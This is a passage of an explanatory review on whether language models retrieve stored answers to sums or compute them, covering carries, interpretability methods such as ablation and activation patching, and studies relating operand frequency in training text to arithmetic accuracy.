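# Operand frequency, carries, and whether language models look up sums or compute them

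## Adding numbers by lookup or by computation

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It is not explicitly programmed to add, but a capable model given "246+155=" continues with 401, without using a calculator or writing out any working. Models do get some sums wrong, and they tend to do better when the operands, the numbers being added, were common in the text they learned from, and worse on certain sums that involve a carry.

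Either pattern could be a clue to how a model gets its answers. The model may recall the answers to familiar sums and compute the rest, or it may compute every sum by a single procedure that is less reliable when there are carries. Researchers can rarely tell which is true from test scores, so they have experimented on the models' internals, disabling parts and copying signals recorded while the model processes one sum into its processing of another.

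### Columns that cannot settle their own carry

Column addition starts at the right. For 246+152, the units give 6+2=8, the tens give 4+5=9 and the hundreds give 2+1=3, so the answer is 398. If the second number is 155 instead, the units give 6+5=11, so the units digit is 1 and 1 is carried. The tens digits still sum to 9, but the carry makes 10, so the tens digit is 0 and 1 is carried again. The hundreds give 2+1+1=4, and the answer is 401. Changing the last digit of one operand has changed every digit of the answer.

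Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, write the procedure as a recursion. Number the columns from 0 at the right. Let tᵢ be the column sum, meaning the two digits in column i added together without any carry, and let cᵢ be the carry that arrives there, with c₀ = 0. Then

answer digit: sᵢ = (tᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10

carry to the next column: cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊(tᵢ + cᵢ) / 10⌋

where "mod 10" keeps the last digit and the brackets round down.

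In most columns, the two digits alone determine whether there is an outgoing carry. *Number Cookbook* (2024) points out that a column sum of 8 or less never produces a carry and a column sum of 10 or more always does. A column that sums to 9 is undecided, because it produces a carry if and only if it receives one. Ten of the hundred possible digit pairs sum to 9, so in random numbers about one column in ten is undecided.

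Undecided columns and carries can occur separately. The sum 246+152 has an undecided column but no carry, while 252+163=415 has a carry into the hundreds but no undecided column. An experiment that sorts sums only by whether they contain a carry will group easy and hard cases together.

A carry that passes through undecided columns forms a chain. A chain of length d starts d columns to the right of the digit it finally reaches. For the first digit of the answer, 252+163 has a chain of length 1 and 246+155 has a chain of length 2. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses 381+619=1000 as an example of a hard carry, with a chain of length 3, and *Number Cookbook* gives 44445+55556=100001 as a worst case, with a chain of length 5. Long chains are rare in random numbers because each further undecided column makes a chain ten times less likely. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) instead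 counts the undecided columns in a row, which gives one less for the same chain and also counts runs that no carry enters.

### Writing the first digit first

Language models write the digits of a sum in the opposite order from column addition. They produce text in tokens, which are chunks drawn from a fixed vocabulary, and predict each token from all the text before it. In Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, every digit is its own token. The first token after "246+155=" is therefore the hundreds digit, which depends on the carries from both the ones and the tens columns.

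When the model writes the first digit of the sum, all six operand digits are already in the text, but it must work out the carry before it has written anything. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) reports that training small models to write the last digit first markedly improved their addition. In that order, each step needs only two digits and a carry. The carry is easy to recover from the digit just written. If the tens digits are 4 and 5, for example, a 0 in the tens place of the sum means that a carry came in, and a 9 means that none did. In the ordinary order, the first digit depends on all the digits in both operands. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes the same mismatch, in which carries move from right to left while the model writes from left to right.

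*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* finds that a language model could in principle add while writing the digits in the ordinary order, left to right, though the algorithm is more complicated. Engineers who design adding circuits have dealt with a similar problem, since a simple adder has to wait while a carry ripples from right to left. A carry-lookahead adder avoids most of the wait by working out for all columns at once whether each would create a carry by itself and whether it would pass one on, then combining the results. A model that answers 246+155 correctly might have learned something of this kind, or it might have a shortcut that happens to cover the case.

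Some models split numbers into tokens differently. Meta's Llama-3-8B usually treats three digits as one token, so it reads "147+255=" as four tokens and produces 402 as one. The sum still involves carries, but the model has to account for all of them in a single prediction.

### What happens inside a single prediction

The models discussed here are transformers, the design behind most current language models. During pretraining, a transformer predicts the next token across a huge collection of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its numerical settings, or weights, to reduce its errors. Researchers count how often a number occurs in this text to get its operand frequency, which differs from the frequency of a whole equation. For example, the text may contain 246 many thousands of times but never contain 246+155.

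To make a prediction, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, which update them. The list at each token's position is called the residual stream. Each component of the model reads from this stream and adds its output to it, so later components can use what earlier ones produced.

The model's two main kinds of part are attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), attention heads mostly move information from one position to another, while MLP blocks transform the information within a position. Addition therefore relies on attention heads to bring the operands' digits together at the position where the answer will appear. After the last layer, the model converts the final state of the residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary.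 Researchers call the internal signals along the way activations.

Pythia-410m is a small open model that researchers often study. It has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, and its residual stream holds 1,024 numbers at each position. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) count 80,581 connections through which one part of this model can pass its output to another in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

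### Circuits, ablation, patching and probes

Few of those connections matter for any one task. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that reproduces most of its behaviour on a task, and its faithfulness is how much of that behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is disabled. Researchers often find circuits by testing connections step by step and keeping only those whose removal changes the output by more than a set amount. For a simple copying task in Pythia-410m, Makou and colleagues found circuits with about 4 percent of the connections.

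Ablation means disabling part of a model to see what fails. An experimenter can overwrite the part's output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the average, since zero has no special meaning inside a model. Both methods are imprecise. If an attention head helps the model detect that the text contains a sum, ablating it will ruin addition even if the head does none of the adding.

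Activation patching is more selective, and the two sums from the start of this section suit it well:

1. Run the model on 246+155 and save its activations.
2. Run it on 246+152, but overwrite the output of one attention head with the saved output from the first run.
3. Check whether the first digit of the answer has moved from 3 towards 4.

If it has, that head's output was enough to deliver the effect of the carry. The two questions differ in a single digit, so everything they share stays the same. Parts that add the hundreds digits 2 and 1 therefore do the same work in both runs, and this pair of questions will not reveal them.

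Copying a signal from the sum that shows the behaviour into the one that lacks it tests whether the signal is sufficient, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results. If an output needs two parts together, restoring only one does not recover the output, but breaking either one destroys it. If either part is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the output, and breaking only one leaves it intact.

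A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some quantity from a model's activations without altering the model. It might, for instance, read the last digit of the answer before the model has written it. A successful probe shows that the quantity is present, but not that the model uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this kind of research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that conclusions based only on the presence of information need care.

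### Lookup and computation

With these tools, one can test whether a model looks up a sum or computes it. A model looks up a sum if it retrieves an answer stored for that particular input, and computes it if it follows steps that also apply to inputs it has never seen. For example, a model that stored "401" as the answer to "246+155" would be looking it up. Covering all pairs of three-digit operands this way would take 810,000 entries, or about half as many if the model ignored the order of the operands.

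In practice, lookup and computation are mixed, as in school addition. A child who adds 246 and 155 on paper remembers that 6+5 is 11. The standard method uses a hundred such single-digit facts and a rule for carrying to add numbers of any length. The first version of the IBM 1620, a small scientific computer announced in 1959, worked similarly. It had no conventional arithmetic circuitry and added by looking up single-digit sums in a table in its memory. Programmers could change the table to make the machine add in certain other number bases.

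The question of lookup or computation can only be answered for a particular input. The IBM machine looked up 6+5 and computed 246+155. Researchers have found a table inside Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a table does not by itself show that a model memorizes sums. That depends on how large the stored pieces are and whether the model combines them by steps that also work on new sums.

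New sums are therefore the natural test, and numbers longer than those in training make it more severe. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applied this more severe test to Llama-3.2-1B after extra training on arithmetic. The last digits of both operands could be read from the model's activations, but the last digit of their sum was nearly absent. Improving these representations did little for longer numbers, on which accuracy still collapsed. This is evidence against a general procedure but does not prove lookup. According to the paper, a longer number tests both representing the number and carrying out the addition, and a model could fail at the first while having a sound method for the second.

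### Two routes, or one route with an added part

Two quite different designs would make a language model need a particular attention head for sums with a carry but not for other sums.

In one design, the model has two separate routes, each a set of model parts that can produce the answer. Some property of the input determines which route the model uses. For example, the model might retrieve a stored answer when the operands are familiar and calculate the answer when they are not.

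In the other design, every sum passes through the same components for adding digits, and an extra head adds 1 when there is a carry. The head contributes nothing or almost nothing to other sums. Calling this a switch between two methods would be misleading, just as it would be for a child who carries a 1 when the units come to more than 9.

Disabling the extra head damages only the sums with a carry, whether the model has two routes or a shared one, so that experiment can't distinguish the two designs. A test that can is to look for parts whose loss damages sums without a carry but not sums with one. Such parts should exist only if there are two routes, because in a shared route whatever handles sums without a carry also handles sums with one.

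Language models can have two routes for the same task. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that one group of attention heads copies text token by token and another copies the meaning of whole words. In Llama-2-7b, an older Meta model, disabling the token heads broke the copying of nonsense strings but not translation, while disabling the word-meaning heads damaged translation but not the copying of nonsense strings. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have copied exactly.

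Copying ordinary English words still worked after either ablation, so either route was enough for those inputs. "Switch" is therefore not quite the right word even here, because two routes can run side by side, with the input determining only which of them can produce an answer.

### Four grades of evidence for a switch

Claims that carries or operand frequency change a model's route rest on evidence of very different strength. It helps to sort that evidence into four grades, from weakest to strongest:

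1. Accuracy differs between two classes of input.
2. The circuits that researchers find for the two classes differ.
3. Each class's circuit fails on the other class.
4. Disabling one route harms only its own class, and the same holds for the other route.

A difference in accuracy between sums is weak evidence that a model uses two methods, because a single method can be less accurate on some inputs than on others. Sums with long carry chains are harder for any method, so a model with only one would likely make more mistakes on them.

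Finding different circuits for two tasks doesn't by itself show that a model uses separate mechanisms, because circuit searches can return different results even when nothing relevant has changed. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) reports that the same arithmetic expressions yield different circuits when the instruction is to spell them out and when it is to calculate. Separate mechanisms are plausible there, since the two tasks require different things. But Makou and colleagues ran their search three times on fresh samples of the same kind of input, and in their largest model, Pythia-1.4b, only about a quarter of the connections appeared all three times. The circuits still performed equally well on one another's inputs. When several sets of connections can do the same job, small differences between samples can determine which one the search returns.

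To guard against this, the circuit found on each class of sums can be tested on the other class. If it works there, the differences between the two circuits did not affect the result. If the circuit for plain sums fails on carry sums, it may only lack the part that supplies the carry, as would be expected if both classes shared a route and carry sums used an added part. Evidence for two routes therefore requires each circuit to fail on the other class.

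Makou and colleagues built a case in which the right answer was known in advance. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and under the other it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those seven, disabling the attention heads in three of the four layers impaired copying but preserved the memorized answers, while disabling the MLP blocks in the same layers impaired the memorized answers but preserved copying. Circuits from these six models scored 0.999 on their own rule and 0.577 on the other, in a test where guessing between the two rules' answers would score about 0.5. This is a real switch, supported by evidence of the third and fourth grades, but the experimenters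 designed the task to require one.

The fourth grade has a counterpart in the study of brain injuries. *Vocabulary and the Brain* (2016) describes a double dissociation, in which some patients can speak but not sing and others can sing but not speak. Patients who can speak but not sing would prove little on their own, since singing might be the more fragile skill. Similarly, almost any damage to a model may hurt the hard sums first, so an ablation that harms only carry sums must be paired with one that harms only sums without carries.

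An ablation that does no harm is harder to interpret, because models sometimes contain backup heads, which contribute little until another head is disabled and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup replaced about 70 percent of the disabled part's contribution. A head can therefore matter a good deal in the intact model even when removing it has little effect.

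## Arithmetic accuracy and number frequency in GPT-J and Pythia

The first evidence that operand frequency matters came from test scores, the weakest of the four grades of evidence. Comparing a model's scores with its training text requires access to that text, which most companies keep private. The research group EleutherAI had published both its models and their training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested three of these models: GPT-J-6B, which has about 6 billion weights, and the smaller GPT-Neo-2.7B and GPT-Neo-1.3B.

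They reasoned that a model that has learned to multiply should be about as accurate on "24 times X" as on "23 times X", regardless of how often each number appears in its training text. But GPT-J-6B's accuracy, averaged over second operands from 1 to 50, was more than 20 percentage points higher with 24, the more common number, than with 23.

### The gap between common and rare operands

The training text is the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English documents from 22 sources. Razeghi and colleagues counted every integer of up to six digits in it. They tested first operands below 100, all among the 200 most frequent numbers in the Pile, with second operands from 1 to 50. This gave 5,000 test cases each for addition and multiplication. A typical question was "Q: What is 23 times 18? A:", preceded by up to 16 solved examples. They averaged the results over five random choices of examples.

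They summarized the effect of frequency in one number:

gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

Given two solved examples, GPT-J-6B got 35.9 percent of the multiplications right. Of the hundred first operands, its accuracy was 77.6 points higher on the ten most common than on the ten rarest, so it averaged at most 22.4 percent on the rarest. On addition, it got 88.2 percent right, and the gap was 16.8 points.

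Razeghi and colleagues also counted how often the two operands, or the first operand and the answer, occur within five words of each other. The table gives GPT-J-6B's accuracy in percent and its gaps in percentage points.

| Task | Solved examples | Accuracy | Gap by first operand | Gap by both operands | Gap by first operand and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
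| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 77.7 | 82.6 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 27.3 | 31.0 |
| Addition, operation hidden | 16 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 47.2 | 49.9 |

The gaps grow from left to right, and the largest come from counting the operand and the answer together. There are two mundane reasons for this growth, although it looks like a sign of lookup, since a model can only store the answer to 24×18 if 24 and 432 have appeared near each other in its training text.

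One difference is that counting two numbers together groups the questions more finely than counting one. Counting 24 alone puts 24×2 and 24×47 in the same group, so each tenth of the frequency ranking mixes easy and hard questions. Counting a pair of numbers almost always identifies a single equation, so the top tenth can consist almost entirely of easy questions.

That doesn't explain the last step, from counting both operands to counting one operand and the answer, because both of these counts single out an equation. The size of the answer probably matters here. The number 4,171 is rare in any text, so 97×43 falls to the bottom of the ranking whether or not anyone wrote that equation down. Products in this test go up to 4,950, while sums never exceed 149, so if answer size is behind the last step, the gap should grow less for addition. With two examples it does, rising by 0.2 points for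 addition and 10.6 for multiplication. With 16 examples the difference is much less clear.

The last row of the table is from a version of the test that replaced the word "plus" with "#", so the model had to infer the operation from the examples. The sums were the same, but the gap by first operand more than doubled. This is hard to explain if the gap simply reflects which sums the model has stored, since it would have stored the same ones in both versions. Lookup could still explain the result if the best-learned answers are easier to retrieve when the question doesn't name the operation.

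The gap also vanished on one task, converting decades to years. With eight examples, GPT-J-6B reached 99.6 percent on this task with no gap, but only 45.4 percent on converting years to months, with a gap of 55.0 points. Both tasks multiply by a fixed number, but multiplying by 10 only takes an extra zero, and Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the model had generalized there. However, the absence of a gap adds little to the high score, because the gap cannot exceed ten times the error rate. If 0.4 percent of all answers are wrong, at most 4 percent are wrong in the rarest tenth, so the gap could not have exceeded 4 points.

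### The gap grows as the model learns

EleutherAI trained GPT-J and the GPT-Neo models with different code and data order, so they differ in more than size. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) removed these differences by training models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, on the same text in the same order. They also saved many intermediate versions of each model, called checkpoints. They then repeated the arithmetic test with first operands from 0 to 99, and for each checkpoint they counted only the text that the model had seen by then.

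The table shows the gap for multiplication, in points, after four solved examples.

| Training steps | 160 million weights | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

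Biderman and colleagues describe a "phase change" after 65,000 steps, when models with 2.8 billion weights or more begin to show the correlation. The rise looks more gradual in their own numbers, since both larger models already had gaps of about 30 points at 39,000 steps.

The gap between a model's accuracy on common and rare numbers depends partly on how often it answers correctly at all. A model that gets every question wrong has no gap, and the Pythia models with fewer than a billion weights rarely answered correctly at any stage. Once a model starts to succeed, the gap widens if it masters common numbers before rare ones, and should then shrink as its accuracy on rare numbers catches up. GPT-J-6B's addition, with high accuracy and a modest gap, may have been at that later stage. We would expect the same pattern whether a model was storing answers or learning a method, so this table doesn't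 establish that larger models rely more on memory.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer a reason for the effect of size. They analyse a simplified model that learns several tasks at once and has room for only N features, meaning directions in the data that it can use for its predictions. The best such model keeps the N features with the highest utility, where

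utility = how often the task occurs × how much the feature helps on that task

Small models therefore lack the features that only rare tasks need. The researchers then trained real language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights and inserted new tasks into the training text at controlled rates. Only the larger models learned tasks that were both rare and complex. The researchers varied how often tasks appeared, not numbers, so applying this result to operands is a guess. But the ranking applies equally to stored answers and steps in a calculation, so models should do better on common inputs whether they look up sums or compute them.

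### Common numbers are also small and round

Common and rare numbers differ in more than frequency. Ni (2026) notes in the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* that small integers, round numbers and common dates dominate the numbers in training text. Smaller operands also give shorter products, such as 141 for 3×47 compared with 4,559 for 97×47. Some of the 77.6-point gap must therefore come from differences in how hard the multiplications are.

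Comparing 24 with 23 avoids this problem because the two are nearly the same size. However, 23 is prime and 24 has many divisors. Multiples of 24 always end in an even digit, while multiples of 23 can end in any digit, so a blind guess at the last digit is right twice as often for 24. Divisors can also affect how transformers learn. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) describes a small model that learned to find the remainder when a power is divided by a given number. Its accuracy when dividing by 23, 46, 69 and 92 jumped from 20 to 100 percent during the same short period of training, presumably because all four are multiples of 23.

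Addition problems with round operands involve fewer carries. Among the second operands from 1 to 50, every last digit occurs five times, so the last digit of the first operand determines how many of the fifty sums carry out of the units column. None do when the first operand is 20, but 45 do when it is 29. Round numbers are also common in text, so some of what looks like an effect of operand frequency in these sums could be an effect of carries. Neither Razeghi and colleagues nor Biderman and colleagues sorted their sums by carry.

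Frequency also affects how numbers are split into tokens. Ni explains that the usual method gives frequent strings of characters their own token, so 12345 might be a single token while 12346 is split in two. Digits with the same place value then no longer line up. Operands below 100 are usually single tokens, so in these tests the problem mainly concerns the longer products. Llama 3's three-digit tokens avoid this problem for numbers up to 999. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Singh and Strouse in which the way numbers were split affected even a frontier model's accuracy and produced systematic errors.

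### Counting letters and words

The best attempt to separate the effects of a number's frequency and its size used counting instead of arithmetic. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lists of 1 to 100 letters or words and asked how many there were, with 30 lists of each length. OpenAI had not released the models' training text, so they estimated how common each number was from a billion words of C4, a public collection of web pages.

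Accuracy should fall as lists get longer, both because longer lists are harder to count and because larger numbers are rarer. In all four combinations of model and task, accuracy correlated more strongly with the number's frequency than with its size. When GPT-4 counted words, for example, the rank correlation was 0.84 with frequency and 0.70 with size, though when GPT-3.5 counted letters, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.84 and 0.81. Size had a separate effect on accuracy in letter counting, but no statistically significant one in word counting.

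A second test controlled for size. McCoy and colleagues picked numbers at least twice as common as their neighbours and compared each with the two numbers below it and the two above, which average to the common number. Both models were much more accurate when the correct count was the common number. In one example, GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29.

This separates the effect of frequency from that of size, but not from that of roundness. A number twice as common as its neighbours is usually round, like 30 among 28, 29, 31 and 32. Also, the test concerns the frequency of the answer, since a counting question contains no operand.

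Still, the result weakens the case for inferring lookup from frequency effects. A list of arbitrary words is very unlikely to have appeared in the training text along with its length, so the model had no stored answer to retrieve, yet frequency had a strong effect. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to training on text prediction, which teaches a model which outputs are likely in general. The less certain the model is about a particular question, the more it relies on those general likelihoods. For example, a model that had counted to roughly 29 would tend to answer 30, the more common number.

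Something similar could happen in addition and multiplication. Common operands tend to have common answers, so part of the apparent effect of operand frequency may come from the frequency of the answer. McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the output generally mattered more than that of the input. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. When the task was to encode sentences, so that the probability of the input varied instead, its accuracy was 21 percent for likely sentences and 11 percent for unlikely ones.

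*Benford's Curse* (2025) found a comparable bias in single digits. The digits in the training text of OLMo 2, a family of open models, follow Benford's law, meaning that small leading digits are more common than large ones. When models made numerical mistakes, the first wrong digit was skewed even more toward small digits. Disabling the neurons the researchers linked to the bias corrected some of the mistakes, which is causal evidence that a preference for common outputs produces errors.

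### A better grasp of common numbers

Frequency could also help before the addition begins. If a model represents common numbers more clearly, it could compute every sum in the same way and still get more sums of common numbers right.

This is less likely for the operands in these tests, because even those that Razeghi and colleagues call rare occurred millions of times in the Pile. They deliberately chose common numbers, expecting the models to represent them reliably. The large counts do not make lookup much more likely, though. Most mentions of 23 are presumably ages, dates and page numbers, so a million of them could include very few instances of 23×18. Finding out how many would require searching the Pile for the equations themselves.

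For facts, there is good evidence that frequency and representation are connected. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single linear formula could replace a model's own computation for a relation such as the one from a country to its capital, so that changing the country's representation would change the capital accordingly. In two OLMo models, the formula's success correlated at 0.82 with how often the two names occurred together and at 0.66 with how often the first name occurred at all. The formula worked almost perfectly once the names in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B and 2,000 times in GPT-J, the model whose arithmetic Razeghi and colleagues had tested. In the OLMo models, this held regardless of how far training had progressed by then.

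These thresholds are far below a million, though they apply to pairs of names, not single numbers. If numbers behaved similarly, GPT-J would have had ample exposure to every operand in the test. But for capitals, as for products, the count of both terms together predicts performance better than the count of one. Since a model can only look up a capital, this similarity favours lookup in multiplication, but only weakly given the effect of answer size.

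Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, examined representations of numbers directly. They worked with embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model assigns to each token before any layer has processed it, in models that give every integer from 0 to 999 its own token. They built a probe on the earlier finding that number embeddings follow wave-like patterns:

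1. Describe each integer by a fixed set of sine and cosine values.
2. Train the probe to compress both these values and the embeddings into lists of 100 numbers, so that each embedding matches its own integer.
3. Give the probe the embedding of a number it did not see in training, and let it choose the best match among all the integers.

The probe was right almost every time in every model except OLMo 2 32B. Kadlčík and colleagues also checked whether the models' mistakes involved numbers that the probe had misread. In three OLMo 2 models, 21 to 41 percent of addition errors involved such numbers, compared with 1 to 8 percent in three Llama 3 models. In one of those Llama 3 models, none of the subtraction errors did.

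These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how many numbers the probe misread, but we can make a comparison for the smallest Llama 3 model. The probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999, and the addition test used operands from 1 to 499, so 4 was apparently the only misread operand. That number appears in about 0.4 percent of the possible pairs, but sums with a misread operand made up 4.6 percent of the errors, more than ten times that share.

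Kadlčík and colleagues also adjusted the four misread embeddings to fit the pattern of the others, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On additions involving any of the four numbers, the error rate fell from 17.6 to 13.0 percent, and on multiplications from 8.5 to 7.7 percent. The experiment is small, but it shows that an imprecise embedding can cause wrong answers and that correcting it helps, even without giving the model new sums to memorize.

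Kadlčík and colleagues did not count how often numbers appear in any training text, and two of the four numbers that the probe misread, 0 and 4, must be among the most common. Their results are therefore no evidence for Ni's suggestion that rare numbers have less precise embeddings, though it may well be true. Most errors also involved only numbers that the probe read correctly.

In the two smallest models, OLMo 2 1B and Llama 3 1B, the same attention heads were active whether the answer was right or wrong, and the model merely gave its wrong answers a lower probability. Kadlčík and colleagues see this as "a difference in degree rather than kind". They compared right answers with wrong ones and did not compare the circuits for common and rare numbers, but a single method that sometimes fails would produce this result.

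### Newer models and deliberate changes to frequency

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the operand count on a newer open model, and the scores from 2022 and 2023 describe older ones. On sums of two numbers below 500, without solved examples, Kadlčík and colleagues measured error rates of 0.24 percent for Llama 3 8B, 0.05 percent for OLMo 2 32B, and 0.00 percent for Microsoft's Phi 4. The accuracy gap between common and rare operands cannot exceed ten times the error rate, so it could be at most 2.4 points for Llama 3 8B and 0.5 points for OLMo 2 32B. A useful repetition would need much longer numbers. Most of these hardly ever appear in text, so researchers would probably have to count three-digit tokens instead of whole operands.

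A more accurate model can still show the effect. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason in writing before answering, did much better than its predecessors on many of the tests from *Embers of Autoregression*, but *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1 was still sensitive to probability in the same ways.

A recount could be done with existing resources. The training text of OLMo 2 is public, and a search tool written by Merullo and colleagues counted 10,000 terms in about 2 trillion tokens in roughly a day on 900 processors. The closest work so far is the digit count in *Benford's Curse*.

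No one seems to have deliberately changed how often particular operands appear in a language model's pretraining data and then tested its addition. Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim themselves, so they called for such experiments. Researchers have run them on other tasks. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on ordinary text mixed with sentences that compare two countries by area. A few countries get most of the mentions in ordinary text. OLMo 2's training text, for example, contains "China" 441 million times and "Luxembourg" 6.8 million times. Early in training, the models chose whichever country had appeared more often. Later they chose by position in the question, and finally by actual area. When the researchers selected text that mentions all countries about equally often, the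 early preference for common names became much weaker and the models began to choose by area sooner.

So frequency did cause the early behaviour. But with ordinary text, the models remained more accurate when the right answer was the more common country, even late in training, when actual area best predicted their choices. Razeghi and colleagues had suggested that the absence of a frequency gap may be a necessary condition for claiming that a model reasons. Judging by this experiment, that condition is too strict, because a model can learn a correct method and keep some of its old bias. However, such a bias can affect country comparisons more easily than addition, because the right answer is always one of the two names in the question.

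Evening out the training data can also lower accuracy. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) describes small models trained on the Collatz sequence, in which each even number n is followed by n/2 and each odd number n by 3n + 1. The models had trouble with the rare starting numbers that end in a long run of ones in binary. When the researchers made long runs as common as short ones in the training data, a model that read numbers in base 24 stayed at about 100 percent accuracy, but one that read them in base 45 fell from 71.8 percent to zero. In earlier work by Charton on a different problem, a more balanced distribution had greatly improved performance.

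Word frequency has a similar influence outside arithmetic. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on different collections of text and tested them on ten non-arithmetic benchmarks. On every benchmark, models did better the more closely the word frequencies in their training text matched those of the test. They could raise scores by selecting documents for a better match, though this also changes the topics of the text.

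An experiment on operands could avoid that problem. Biderman and colleagues took partly trained Pythia models and repeated the last 7 percent of training with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones, which reduced a measure of gender bias. The same method could add many mentions of a rare number, such as 83, in sentences that contain no arithmetic. If accuracy on sums with 83 then rose, stored answers could not be the reason, because the model would have seen no new ones. A complementary test would repeat particular sums and leave others out. Marques and colleagues describe a toolkit suited to a small version of this test, though their manual reports no results. The toolkit trains a model further on the 81 sums of two digits from 1 to 9, can hold back 24 of them, and lets the experimenter set how often each sum is repeated.

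## Searches for stored answers in training text and in weights

Researchers can check whether the training text contained a particular sum, such as 246+155, by searching for the sum itself. They cannot tell this from operand counts. OpenAI ran such a search for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, two years before Razeghi and colleagues published their operand counts.

### Searching GPT-3's training text for the test sums

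Brown and colleagues, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), tested GPT-3 on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random examples of each. After seeing some solved examples, it got every two-digit addition right, along with 80.2 percent of three-digit additions and 94.2 percent of three-digit subtractions. The researchers then searched the training text for each three-digit problem in two forms (for our example, "246 + 155 =" and "246 plus 155"). They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the subtractions. Even if GPT-3 had memorized all 17, they would account for only about 1 percent of its correct three-digit additions.

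The search did not cover two-digit additions. Only 10,000 of these are possible, so GPT-3's perfect score on them could come from a stored table. Razeghi and colleagues measured the effect of operand frequency in this same range, so the search does not rule out lookup as an explanation for that effect.

Brown and colleagues also found that GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that it was trying to compute the sum instead of reading it from a table. Forgetting the first carry in 246+155, for example, gives 391 instead of 401, and a table of correct answers would not contain that mistake.

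However, 391 is the right answer to 246+145. Forgetting one carry always makes the result too small by 10, 100 or another power of ten, so the wrong answer is the right answer to a neighbouring sum. A model that retrieved answers to similar sums would therefore sometimes seem to forget a carry too. One could tell retrieval from forgotten carries by checking whether answers are too small by 10 more often when the units column produces a carry than when it doesn't. Brown and colleagues don't report how often this error occurs in each case.

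### What a search for equations misses

The training text could contain the answer to 246+155 in many forms that neither search string matches. The operands could be in the other order, or written one above the other as in a school exercise. They could be two entries in an invoice with 401 as the total, or part of the subtraction 401−155=246.

These other forms could explain most of GPT-3's correct additions only if they covered nearly 50 times as many sums as the search found. Swapping the operands would only roughly double the number, so tables and totals would have to supply most of the rest. That seems unlikely, but no one appears to have measured it. Differences in format can hide test questions from a search. Using a broader search for overlapping wording, Brown and colleagues found that 132 items from the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, were in the training text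 in a different format from the one they had used.

A model might also retrieve the answer to a sum that resembles the question. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) gives a possible example. GPT-3 correctly gave 99999999 for 12345678+87654321, a sum that probably appears on many web pages. When the researchers dropped the last digit of the second number, GPT-3 gave the same answer instead of 21111110. They suspected that it had memorized the original sum. But a model that aligned the two numbers on the left instead of the right would get 99999998, so misaligned addition could explain every digit of the wrong answer except the last.

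Looser searches can catch near matches. For *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), researchers at Google took 100 competition problems that their model had solved and read the 250 most similarly worded passages in its mathematical training text. None contained any of the problems. Searching for similar wording is less useful for bare sums, since 246+155 and 246+156 look almost the same but have different answers.

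### Tracing answers to training documents

Finding an equation in the training text doesn't show that the model relies on it. Influence functions address this by estimating how the model's answer would change if one training document had counted for slightly more. Retraining the model for every document would be far too expensive, so researchers use an approximation:

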